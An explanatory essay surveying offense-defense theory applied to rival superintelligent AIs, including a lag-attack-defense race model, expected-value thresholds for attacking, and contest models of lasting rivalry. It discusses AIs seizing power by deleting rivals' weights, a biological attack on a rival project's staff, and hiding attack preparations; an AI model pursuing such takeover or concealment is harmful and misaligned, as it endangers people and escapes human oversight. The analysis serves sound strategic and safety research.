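# Offense and defense among superintelligent AIs, and whether a world of rivals can last

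## What would it mean for attack or defense to dominate among rival AIs?

A superintelligent AI is an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy, research and engineering. Several companies are trying to build one, and if more than one succeeds, the world could hold several such AIs with different goals and no authority above them. Whether they would keep coexisting depends heavily on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully, given both sides' technology and resources. Political scientists developed the idea to explain wars between states. Because no superintelligent AI exists yet, the evidence for it comes only from theory and human military history.

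Suppose an AI reaches superintelligence two months ahead of a rival. It finds flaws in the software that runs the rival's data centers, breaks in, and within a week deletes every copy of the rival's weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained AI model. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes this as the hope behind one strategy for racing to build AI, which is to get the first self-improving system and count on it to improve so fast that it cripples rivals only slightly behind.

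In the other case, two AIs each run on hardware spread over thousands of sites. Either could wreck perhaps a tenth of the other's machines, but only by using up half of its own resources, and neither thinks the trade is worth making. These AIs may want each other gone just as much as the AIs in the first case do. The two cases differ in how much of its own resources an attacker must use up and how much damage it can do.

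### One power or several

The vocabulary for these endings comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

A singleton could be a machine, a world republic, a dictatorship, or a population whose members have all come to hold the same values. It could even rest on a moral code that enforces itself, if enough agents follow the code and can monitor the others. So two AIs that locked themselves into an agreement neither could break might together count as a singleton, although neither had eliminated the other. A surprise attack could produce a simpler kind, a single AI that has beaten the rest.

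A multipolar outcome is a lasting situation in which two or more powers exist and none can eliminate the others. An outcome with a singleton is unipolar. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply both terms to AIs, but use "multipolar" a little more loosely, for any future that several superintelligences shape together, whether by cooperating or fighting.

An AI can make itself a singleton by force if it has a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead large enough to achieve complete domination. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative to the opposition, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a ruler may need to be safe from every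 existing and future attack. An AI would not achieve domination by burning down its rival's data centers if it lost its own in retaliation.

### Jervis and the security dilemma

Even rivals that want nothing from each other can end up fighting, because many of the things that make one state safer make others less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained this problem, called the security dilemma, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A person can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states often lack that kind of option. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever Britain intended. The dilemma arises where no government can enforce promises between the parties, and two superintelligent AIs would be in that position unless humans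 or a third AI could police them.

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables, one of which is whether offense or defense has the advantage. Offense has the advantage when it is "easier to destroy the other's army and take its territory" than to defend one's own. If that advantage is large enough, even a state that is content with what it has must act like an aggressor, because it can only make itself safe by expanding. If defense is strong enough and the states are roughly equal in size, conquest becomes nearly impossible and the lack of a world government matters much less.

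The other variable is whether anyone can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Heavy mobile artillery can be moved into a neighbor's land, unlike a fort, and is especially good at breaking forts. Where the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognize each other, get early warning of an aggressor, and agree to ban the weapons that attackers need. But the difference is often blurred. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

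Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races, reasons to strike first, frequent conquest | A security dilemma, but rivals may find compatible ways to be safe |
| **Postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible, with some warning | Doubly stable |

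Jervis thought that most of history came closest to a world where defense has the advantage but is hard to tell apart from offense. Europe before 1914 looked more like a world where the two are hard to tell apart and offense has the advantage, because leaders wrongly believed that attacking was much easier than defending. Trenches and machine guns had actually made defending easier. Mistaken beliefs about the balance can start a war that the real balance would have discouraged. Superintelligent AIs would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but they would be judging weapons that nobody had ever used.

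AIs seem badly placed to tell whether a rival is preparing to attack or to defend. Searching for flaws in software is a first step both to repairing it and to breaking into it. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, includes the similarity of offense and defense in a long list of proposed features of cyber conflict. Some preparations, such as hardening a data center against attack, would be easier to recognize as defensive, but even those would give rivals only limited reassurance. As Jervis pointed out, Hitler built a line of forts, and a secure western border freed Germany to threaten its other neighbors.

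Jervis concluded that nuclear weapons can have the same effect as an advantage for the defense, even though nobody can block a large nuclear attack. If each side can survive a first strike and still destroy the attacker (a second-strike capability), attacking makes no sense. Two AIs that could each retaliate in this way could likewise be safe from each other, even if neither could stop an attack.

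Some scholars question whether offensive advantage makes the world worse. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, formally models two states with no authority above them and finds that a greater offensive advantage leads to better outcomes under certain conditions. The political scientist James Fearon had earlier suggested that strong offense on land makes the results of war more variable, which may deter cautious leaders. An AI might not share that caution, depending on how it weighed a gamble between total victory and total loss.

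### What "easier" means

Jervis split the balance into two questions. How much must a defender spend to offset each dollar that the other side spends on attack? And with the forces that both sides already have, is it better to strike first or wait to be attacked?

The relative cost of attack and defense matters most in arms races. When defense is cheaper, a state can answer its rival's buildup with a smaller one, the rival responds with a still smaller one, and the race dies out. The advantage of striking first matters most in a crisis, when each side may attack because it fears that the other is about to. Striking first can be an advantage even when defense is cheaper. For example, an AI might be able to repair its software for a hundredth of what it costs a rival to break in, but keep all its weights in one building. A rival that does find a way in would still have a strong reason to strike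 first.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, therefore treat the advantage of striking first as a separate concept, and keep "balance" for how much each side's investment achieves. Let *A* be what the attacker invests and *D* what the defender invests, and let *F(A, D)* be the degree of success that the attacker can expect. A formula of this kind, which turns each side's effort into its chance of winning or its share of the prize, is a contest success function. They derive two measures from it:

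- Ratio-for-success fixes a target level of success, finds the smallest *A* that reaches it against a given *D*, and divides *D* by that *A*. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a $1 million defense, the result is 1/3. A higher number means an easier attack.
- Success-from-a-ratio fixes the ratio between the two budgets and asks how well the attacker can expect to do. With equal budgets, the answer might be a 20% chance of disabling the rival.

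Under an earlier definition by Sean Lynn-Jones, the balance in the $3 million case would be 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe object that this definition implies $6 million must be just enough against $2 million, when the ratio may well change as both sides spend more. They also object that it treats success as all or nothing, which suits capturing a capital city better than disrupting a country's infrastructure.

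Other writers measure the balance by the damage done, or by how far an attacker can coerce others by threatening damage. Damage is an unreliable measure. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a reply to an essay that drew comfort from long-run death rates in war, argues that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. Jervis's cases support this. When offense is strong, victory can be quick and nearly bloodless, while the strong defenses of the First World War produced a deadlock with horrendous casualties. Similarly, an AI might destroy its rival in an afternoon and cause very little measurable damage.

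*What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) compares the value of attacking minus its costs with the value of defending minus its costs. This comparison comes closest to what "acceptable cost" means in the case of the two AIs that leave each other alone. An attack whose costs would far outweigh a modest gain may still be worthwhile if success would bring control of everything.

### Can anyone measure it for a whole technology?

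Many scholars doubt that either attack or defense has a general advantage. The usual rule of thumb for ground war is that an invader needs three times the defender's force, while many people believe that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. Slayton rejects such sweeping claims and argues that analysts can assess the balance only for particular technologies used by organizations with particular skills. Slayton's analysis of Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, suggests that the attacker's advantage shrinks when the target is physical equipment instead of an information network.

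*You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt. 1* takes the objection further in the debate about AI, arguing that technologies have no inherent balance between offense and defense and that outcomes depend mostly on strategy and geopolitics. Anti-ballistic missiles are defensive by design but can be very destabilizing, because a state that can shoot down retaliatory missiles has less to fear from attacking.

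Researchers usually study how the balance between offense and defense is changing. Lohn agrees that defining a single balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable, and instead asks whether AI will shift cyber conflict toward offense or defense from where it stands now. Lohn's review gathers nine arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one, then examines how AI might alter each. It reaches no overall verdict, because AI strengthens some of the arguments, weakens others and leaves some unchanged. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) takes a similar approach, proposing a taxonomy of the factors that shape AI's capacity to cause harm or to protect.

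That reply works well for policy among humans, but less well for the question of whether one AI could eliminate another. A shift toward defense doesn't help the threatened AI if its position only improves from hopeless to bad. The answer depends on the level of the balance, which has to be estimated for a specific pair of rivals. Garfinkel and Dafoe's approach at least makes it sensible to ask about that level, since they define any balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. The question of whether a particular AI, with a particular lead, could delete every copy of another has an answer, even if nobody yet knows enough to give it, while the general question of whether AI favors offense may not have one.

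### Peace, survival and fixed shares

Stability in a world of rival AIs could mean that the AIs do not go to war, that every major power survives, or that each power keeps roughly the share of the world's resources it started with. A system can have one of these kinds of stability without the others.

Two AIs might both survive centuries of war, wrecking each other's outposts without either coming near victory. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's multipolar outcomes can include this kind of long, ineffectual warfare. A major power could also disappear in peacetime if its rival grows faster for long enough that the weaker AI gives up without a fight.

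Each side's share can also swing widely while everyone survives, at least for a time. In Jervis's doubly dangerous world, states "grow and shrink rapidly", whereas a very strong defense would tend to freeze each side's share. A multipolar outcome requires that rivals keep surviving, but their shares can change. A steady decline in one rival's share is still a warning sign, because that rival may eventually become small enough to eliminate.

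### AIs in place of states

The rivals here are AIs acting for themselves, whereas much of the literature is about states that own AIs and use them as tools, or states with no AI at all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's lag-attack-defense model is an exception. It concerns AIs that pursue their own goals, and compares the time the first AI needs to attack with the second AI's delay plus the time it needs to defend. Most other arguments need checking to see what changes when no state is involved.

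The security dilemma explains why states that are content with what they have may still fight. An AI whose goal calls for as many resources as it can get would not be content, however much its rivals reassured it. The offense-defense balance would still determine whether it could win, but mutual misunderstanding would not be the cause of the conflict.

AIs may also differ from states in how vulnerable they are. Jervis argued that the security dilemma is driven mainly by fear of being exploited, and that international politics is less brutal than it could be because states, unlike people, are hard to kill. An AI that runs in one data center may be as easy to destroy as a person, while one with copies on several continents is more like a state. Some of the defender's traditional advantage also comes from soldiers fighting harder on their own soil, and it is not obvious what the equivalent would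 be for an AI.

Lohn's arguments about cyber conflict divide the same way. The arguments that defenders have more bureaucracy than attackers and that attackers lack legitimacy depend on human institutions, so they may matter little between two AIs. The argument that an attacker must get through every layer of defense depends on how computer systems work, so it is more likely to apply.

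## When can the first superintelligent AI eliminate the second?

The first AI to become superintelligent may have a limited time in which its rivals cannot yet protect themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's lag-attack-defense model represents this situation as a race in which the first AI prepares an attack while the second prepares a defense. If the attack is ready first, only one AI is left.

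The model covers any AI that plans strategically, seeks power and can improve itself. Whatever its final goal, such an AI has a reason to attack, because a strong enough rival could block its plans. Neither AI has to be superintelligent at the time of the attack, since Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that any survivor will eventually improve itself to that level.

Four lengths of time describe the race:

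- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is pursuing its own goals and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defense.
- Lag time (LT) is how long after the start of the first AI's takeoff the second AI's takeoff begins.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs, once its takeoff is over, to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defense time (DT) is how long it needs, once its takeoff is over, to plan and carry out a defense.

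An attack, in this model, is any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defense in place. A finished defense always works.

### Why takeoff time cancels out

Count the days from the start of the first AI's takeoff. The first AI can attack on day TT + AT. The second AI starts LT days later and goes through a takeoff of the same length, so its defense is ready on day LT + TT + DT. The first AI wins if

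TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it drops out:

AT < LT + DT

Suppose the second AI is 60 days behind, an attack takes 6 days and a defense takes 3. If takeoff lasts 10 days, the attack comes on day 16 and the defense would be ready on day 73. If takeoff lasts 300 days, the attack comes on day 306 and the defense would be ready on day 363. The defense is 57 days late either way, because a longer takeoff delays both AIs equally.

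The condition is equivalent to AT − DT < LT, so the second AI survives only if attacking takes longer than defending by more than the length of the lead. Defending as fast as the first can attack is not enough, which is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the model is biased toward offense.

Computing power, intelligence and money are not in the formula, but they affect the outcome by changing the attack time, the defense time and the lag. AIs that start without internet access, for example, would need longer both to attack and to defend. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show that such limits can save the second AI. With an attack time of 100, a defense time of 50 and a lag of 51, the first AI wins narrowly, since 100 is less than 50 + 51 = 101. If scarce resources make attack and defense each take 50% longer, the attack needs 150 and the defense is ready at 75 + 51 = 126, so the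 second AI survives. The slowdown helps the second AI only because attacking took longer than defending to begin with.

### Putting probabilities on the race

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways of working with guesses. The simpler way is to rank the three times from shortest to longest, which gives six possible orders. The probabilities below are their illustration of what someone might believe if they expect the lag to last months, attack and defense to take days, and defense to take about half as long as attack.

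| Order, longest first | Does the first AI win? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| LT > AT > DT | Yes | 0.70 |
| LT > DT > AT | Yes | 0.20 |
| DT > AT > LT | Yes | 0.01 |
| DT > LT > AT | Yes | 0.01 |
| AT > LT > DT | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |
| AT > DT > LT | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |

The first AI is sure to win whenever either the lag or the defense time alone is longer than the attack time. That holds in four of the orders, whose probabilities add up to 0.70 + 0.20 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.92. When the attack time is the longest, the first AI still wins if the lag and defense time add up to more than the attack time. For example, if the lag is 6 days and the defense time is 5, an attack that takes 10 days succeeds but one that takes 12 days fails. So the full probability that the first AI wins is between 0.92 and 1.

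The other way is to give each time a probability distribution. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use normal distributions, the familiar bell curves, each described by a mean and a standard deviation (SD). The first AI wins if the margin DT + LT − AT is above zero. If the three times are independent, the mean of the margin is the sum of the means (with attack time subtracted), and its SD is the square root of the summed squares of the three SDs. Taking the unit to be days, their two examples work out as follows:

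| | Long lead, quick attack | Short lead, slow attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lag time | 60 (SD 3) | 15 (SD 3) |
| Attack time | 6 (SD 1) | 30 (SD 3) |
| Defense time | 3 (SD 1) | 3 (SD 1) |
| Mean margin | 3 + 60 − 6 = 57 | 3 + 15 − 30 = −12 |
| SD of the margin | √(9 + 1 + 1) ≈ 3.3 | √(9 + 9 + 1) ≈ 4.4 |
| Chance that the first AI wins | about 1 | about 0.003 |

In the first example, the mean margin is 17 SDs above zero, so the second AI has practically no chance. In the second example, the first AI wins only if the margin is at least 2.75 SDs above its mean, which happens about three times in a thousand.

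These results are extreme partly because the distributions are narrow. Nobody can predict how long a superintelligent attack would take to within three days. Tripling every standard deviation in the second example would raise the first AI's chance from 0.003 to about 0.18. Someone very unsure about all three times should not be confident of either outcome.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally expect attack time to be shorter than the other two. Their main evidence is from cybersecurity. When an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find only one flaw in the defender's software, the defender is safe only if both find the same one, which is unlikely. They note that the advantage may shift toward the defender as both sides invest more, and superintelligent AIs might invest a great deal.

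### How large is the lead today?

The gaps between today's developers are the closest evidence we have on lag time. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability score and tracks which model has the highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, a little over three months. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the same score, about 174, in late November 2026.

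Other developers are further behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. They may now fall up to nine months behind, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

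Small gaps between AI models are hard to measure. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released 47 days later, at 161.0. The margin of error on each score runs from about 158 to 170. That 12-point range equals about ten months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from September 2024, or perhaps six months at the faster rate that 2026 seems to have had. Some of the error probably affects both models alike, but we still cannot tell from the scores which of two close rivals is ahead.

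Public releases may also hide how far one developer is ahead of another. Parekh reports that OpenAI has an unreleased model that predicts text better than any it has released. A developer's lead in internal models could be longer or shorter than its lead in public ones, and outsiders would not know.

With a lag of 47 days and a defense time of 3 days, the first AI would win if it could attack within 50 days. Against a rival seven months behind, it would have about 213 days. The time it would need depends on the method. Beren Millidge, in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects a cyberattack on the rival's computers to be the quickest and guesses that a biological attack on a rival project's staff might take weeks to months. He doubts that an AI could gain enough political power or money in time. So at today's gaps between developers, one in third or fourth place might be safe from every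 method except a cyberattack, and the balance between cyber offense and defense would matter most.

### When is attacking worth the risk?

An AI that could probably win might still choose not to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein extend the model by giving each AI its own probabilities and values, and assume that it picks the action with the highest expected value. Let *p* be the first AI's estimate of its chance of success, which includes the possibility that the second AI never bothers to defend. Let *W* be the value it places on winning, *F* the value of attacking and failing, and *N* the value of not attacking. It attacks if

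*pW* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*

Solving for *p* gives a threshold:

*p* > (*N* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*)

The numerator is how much worse off the attacker is if it fails than if it leaves the rival alone, and the denominator is how much better off it is if it wins than if it fails.

Suppose winning is worth 100, not attacking 50 and failing 40. The threshold is (50 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 10/60, or about 0.17. The AI should attack even if it expects to fail four times out of five, because failure leaves it only slightly worse off than peace. If failure is worth −100 instead, the threshold is (50 + 100) / (100 + 100) = 150/200 = 0.75.

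A confident AI is much harder to deter. An AI that puts its chance of success at 0.92, the lower bound from the table, would attack in both of these cases. If peace is still worth 50, failure would have to be worth less than −525 to deter it. If failure is worth 40, peace would have to be worth more than 95, nearly as much as total victory.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that winning would usually be worth far more to the first AI than peace, and that peace would be only somewhat better than a failed attack. They also point out that peace is risky for the first AI, because the second may later overtake it and attack. On these assumptions, the first AI will usually attack unless the penalty for failure is large.

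They think several AIs would be safer for humans than one, so they suggest ways to change how an AI values victory, peace and failure. A failed attack would be worse for the attacker if the AIs gained a lot from trading with each other, or if the attack led to sanctions or a long war. Peace would be more attractive to an AI that cared little about the distant future, or whose values had an upper limit, because total victory would then add less. They consider these measures more feasible than changing attack or lag times directly. But developers would have to succeed in giving AIs these values, and the AI most likely to attack may be one whose developer failed to give it the intended values.

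The second AI's choice is simpler. If it builds a defense and no attack comes, it wastes some effort, but if it is attacked without a defense, it is destroyed. Suppose it values survival at 100 and destruction at 0, and building a defense subtracts 2 from either outcome. Then it should defend if there is more than a 2% chance that an attack comes and the defense is ready in time.

The second AI could also attack, but its attack would be ready LT days later than the leader's. Against a leader that is building a defense, it could succeed only if AT + LT < DT. With a 60-day lag and a 6-day attack, the leader's defense would have to take more than 66 days to build. While preparing, the second AI would also be exposed to an attack from the leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that letting both AIs choose freely changes little, and that the leader will still tend to attack and the second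 AI to defend. For the leader, this conclusion assumes that a failed attack is about as good as a successful defense, which seems doubtful if the second AI can hit back.

### Doubts about who is ahead, and more than one rival

An AI may not know whether it is ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of an AI that is certain of a six-month gap but only 50% confident that it is the one ahead. If attacks take 6 days, defenses take 3, and both AIs will defend themselves given time, this AI's attack will succeed if it is ahead and fail if it is behind. Its chance of success is therefore 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.17 but below the threshold of 0.75.

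The higher threshold is more realistic here. If the AI is in fact six months behind, the leader may strike it while it is still working on an attack and has no defense. Doubt about who leads therefore discourages attacks, because it lowers the chance of winning and makes a defense more valuable. When two developers' public models have equal scores, an AI at either company might have this doubt, unless it could find out what the other company had not released.

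Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest limiting what AIs know about each other's capabilities. This goes against a common view in political science that uncertainty about relative strength helps cause wars. They reply that information prevents wars mainly by helping sides strike a bargain, and their model leaves bargaining out. If rival AIs can make deals, keeping them ignorant of each other's capabilities might make war more likely.

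Having more rivals also favors defense, because the first AI has to win the race against every one of them to end up alone. If its chance against each of five rivals is 0.9, and the results are independent, its chance of beating all five is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. If its threshold for attacking is a 0.75 chance of success, it would attack one rival or two, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Three rivals would deter it, because its chance would fall to 0.73. It would also have to divide its resources between several attacks, which would probably make each of them slower. Every AI would have more potential attackers, which makes a defense more valuable.

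There could plausibly be five close rivals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* ranks models by how often people prefer their answers. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other, with Alibaba and DeepSeek not far behind. A 25-point lead means people prefer the higher-ranked model only about 54% of the time.

In practice, the results of attacks on different rivals would be correlated. Rival AIs may run on the same kinds of chips, use the same operating systems and rent space from the same cloud companies, so one undiscovered flaw could expose all of them. They would also face the same attacker, whose skill would either be sufficient or not. If the attacker had a 0.9 chance against each of five rivals, and success against one always meant success against the others, the chance of beating all five would also be 0.9. But an attack on one rival might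 warn the rest, which would make them harder to beat. Depending on how the results are correlated, the chance of beating all five can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, and shared weaknesses push it toward 0.9.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favor variety among AIs because AIs with different weaknesses require different attacks. They acknowledge that a method for aligning one AI with human interests may then not work on the others.

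### When takeoff does matter

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the shape of takeoff affects how many AIs survive. If progress starts slowly and then speeds up, the gap between projects grows. Suppose a project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach what Bostrom calls the crossover point, after which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. If a second project starts six months after the first, the first reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, and the second doesn't reach the crossover point until month 15. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage.

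Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of takeoff makes no difference in their model, because it does not change attack time, defense time or lag time. But this result depends on their assumption that outcomes are deterministic, so a finished defense stops any attack, however much stronger the attacker is. They accept that takeoff could matter if the chance of success depended on each side's capability, and leave open which assumption is better. Bostrom's assumption that capability matters seems more realistic. In his example the leader keeps improving throughout the lag, so a defense that would have stopped it in month 12 may be useless by month 15.

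The same lead can matter much more when AI capability grows faster. Suppose both AIs' capability doubles at the same steady rate, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to its capability. If capability doubles every month, an AI with a two-month lead is four times as capable as its rival and has a 0.8 chance of winning. If capability doubles every year, the same lead makes it only 1.12 times as capable, and its chance is 0.53. If small advantages counted for more, both chances would be higher, but the second contest would still be much closer.

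Millidge, writing in January 2026, argues that the main condition for one AI to take over is that it can improve itself fast enough to double its capability in much less time than its lead over its rival. Millidge doubts this will happen, partly because training a new model commonly takes three to six months. A leader three months ahead might then complete at most one round of improvement before its rival reached the leader's earlier level. Getting more computing power and hardware also takes months or years. And if each round of improvement brings a smaller gain than the one before, the rival gradually closes the gap.

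An AI could also improve without a new training run, by rewriting the software around its model in hours or by learning new skills while it works, as people do. Millidge allows for this possibility but doubts that such gains can go far. Meeting the condition would also only put the leader far ahead. It would still have to turn its greater capability into a successful attack before the second AI improved in the same way.

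Other writers disagree about how fast progress must be to give one project a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's argument hosted by Katja Grace (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a very fast jump in capability could do so, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to expect AI to differ from other technologies.

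Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that a single project or AI could gain a decisive advantage over its rivals even in a gradual takeoff. He assumes that AI will bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be equivalent to that 30-year lead. He puts the chance that a single project or AI gets such an advantage at 30% or more.

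A project could get that far ahead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. In Kokotajlo's simplified model, every project can use all published discoveries plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets is ahead of every other project, and its lead grows if it also makes secret discoveries fastest. The argument rests on a historical analogy, and Kokotajlo does not claim to be a historian. Still, the lower figure of 0.3 years is only slightly longer than the longest recent leads at the top, and shorter than the usual gap between American and Chinese models. Today's gaps would only give that large an advantage if progress really became 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

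Leaks could shorten the leading project's lead. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed. Kokotajlo replies that a whole economy is leakier than an AI project, and that even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its own atomic bomb. Stealing an AI may be easier than copying a bomb, because a thief needs only the weights. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that current cybersecurity cannot stop states from stealing weights. A thief with enough hardware and expertise could then catch up almost immediately.

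Theft does less to preserve a balance between AIs than between states. A government that steals the leading AI gains a new tool, but an AI that runs a rival's stolen weights creates another copy of that rival, perhaps with the rival's goals. It would have to change those goals, or study the weights without running them to improve itself. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a disagreement about states. Some analysts expect that a sudden leap to superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage, while others expect spying to make any advantage brief. James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Countermeasures seem more relevant to rival AIs than spying does, because they do not require running a rival's weights.

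Takeoff time also stops canceling out if the two AIs develop at different speeds. The first AI then wins if TT₁ + AT < LT + TT₂ + DT. Suppose the first AI's takeoff lasts 100 days, but the second AI's project has learned from the first and needs only 40. With a 60-day lag, a 6-day attack and a 3-day defense, the attack comes on day 106 and the defense is ready on day 60 + 40 + 3 = 103, so the second AI survives despite starting two months late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that speeds could also differ because making an AI safe for humans may make it slightly less capable. A leader built with more care could then lose part of its lead.

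### If the first attack fails

The model has only one round. If the second AI finishes its defense in time, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count the outcome as multipolar and assume the defense protects it from every later attack. They argue that this simplification is reasonable if the first encounter is likely to be decisive. But surviving a first attack does not guarantee lasting coexistence.

Real defenses weaken over time. The second AI may have fixed every flaw it knew about, but new software brings new flaws, and an attacker that is still improving will find flaws it previously missed. But a failed attack may reveal the attacker's methods. By then the second AI has also finished its takeoff, so it could prepare its own attack.

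Each AI in the model also chooses without knowing the other's choice. If the second AI could see an attack coming, it could stop its other work and focus on defense, and the leader would have to account for that when estimating its chances. The leader would then have a strong reason to hide its preparations, or to prepare for longer before doing anything visible.

Even a small risk adds up over many attacks. If each attack has a 5% chance of succeeding, and the results are independent, the second AI has about a 36% chance of surviving 20 attacks and almost no chance of surviving 200. But if the risk starts at 5% and halves with each new attack, because the defender learns faster than the attacker, its chance of survival stays above about 90% no matter how many attacks there are. Lasting survival therefore requires the danger from each new attack to keep shrinking, or the attacks to stop.

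## Can several rivals stay in balance once none has won at the start?

If no AI wins with an early attack, the rivals go on competing for chips, electricity and factories, and whatever an AI gains in one round helps it compete in the next. An AI that starts slightly ahead can then take a little more each round, until the balance fails without any decisive battle. But if extra strength brings smaller and smaller gains, the others can catch up. Economists have modeled both cases for parties that can either produce things or take them from each other. These models were meant for states, gangs and animals, so their results apply to AIs only where the models' assumptions hold for them.

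### How effort turns into gains

The core of these models is a contest success function. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, survey several kinds, of which the most common is

p₁/p₂ = (F₁/F₂)^m

Here F₁ and F₂ are the two sides' fighting efforts, and p₁ and p₂ are their chances of winning or their shares of the prize. The exponent *m* measures how decisive the contest is. If one side makes twice the effort of the other, it gets twice the share when *m* is 1, four times when *m* is 2, and about 1.4 times when *m* is 0.5.

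Decisiveness depends partly on luck. Suppose each side's performance in battle is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report a 2005 proof by Jia that one family of random factors leads to exactly this formula, with a higher *m* meaning less luck. Superintelligent planners might leave less to chance than human generals do, which would be a reason to expect a high *m* between AIs.

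The effect of *m* builds up over repeated rounds. As a simplified illustration, not taken from any published model, suppose two AIs divide all resources in each round according to the formula, and each one's fighting effort is proportional to the share it won in the previous round. One AI starts with 1.5 times the resources of the other.

| Leader's advantage | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
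| Start | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| After one round | 1.22 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| After two rounds | 1.11 | 1.5 | 5.06 |
| After three rounds | 1.05 | 1.5 | 25.6 |

With *m* at 0.5, the two AIs are nearly equal after three rounds. With *m* at 2, the leader has about 96% of everything, although none of its attacks was decisive on its own.

A different formula can give a different answer. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a version in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio:

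p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(F₂ − F₁)))

Under the difference formula with *k* at 0.1, an effort of 20 against 10 wins 73% of the time, while 200 against 100 wins more than 99.99% of the time. The ratio formula gives both contests the same odds. The choice of formula matters a great deal for AIs, because their capabilities might all grow a thousandfold. If a leader stayed 10% ahead throughout that growth, its odds of winning would stay the same under the ratio formula, but it would become almost certain to win under the difference formula.

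Nobody knows which formula fits, or what *m* would be. As of 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate any of these functions from real conflicts, so economists had no measured value even for human wars. For AIs we can only guess, and there are reasons to expect either a high or a low *m*. A single software flaw might open all of a rival's machines at once, so a slight edge in finding flaws could decide the conflict, which would mean a high *m*. But if the rival's machines run varied software at thousands of sites, an attacker would take the easiest targets first and find each one after that harder, which would mean a low *m*.

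### Hirshleifer's two conditions

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995) uses the ratio formula to ask when a world without a ruler can last. He defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Anarchy in this sense can be quite orderly. The version in a later book (Hirshleifer, 2009) gives examples including gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners fighting off claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals fighting over harems.

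Each party in the model divides its resources between production and fighting. Hirshleifer finds that anarchy can last only if decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting brings strongly diminishing returns, and if every party's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

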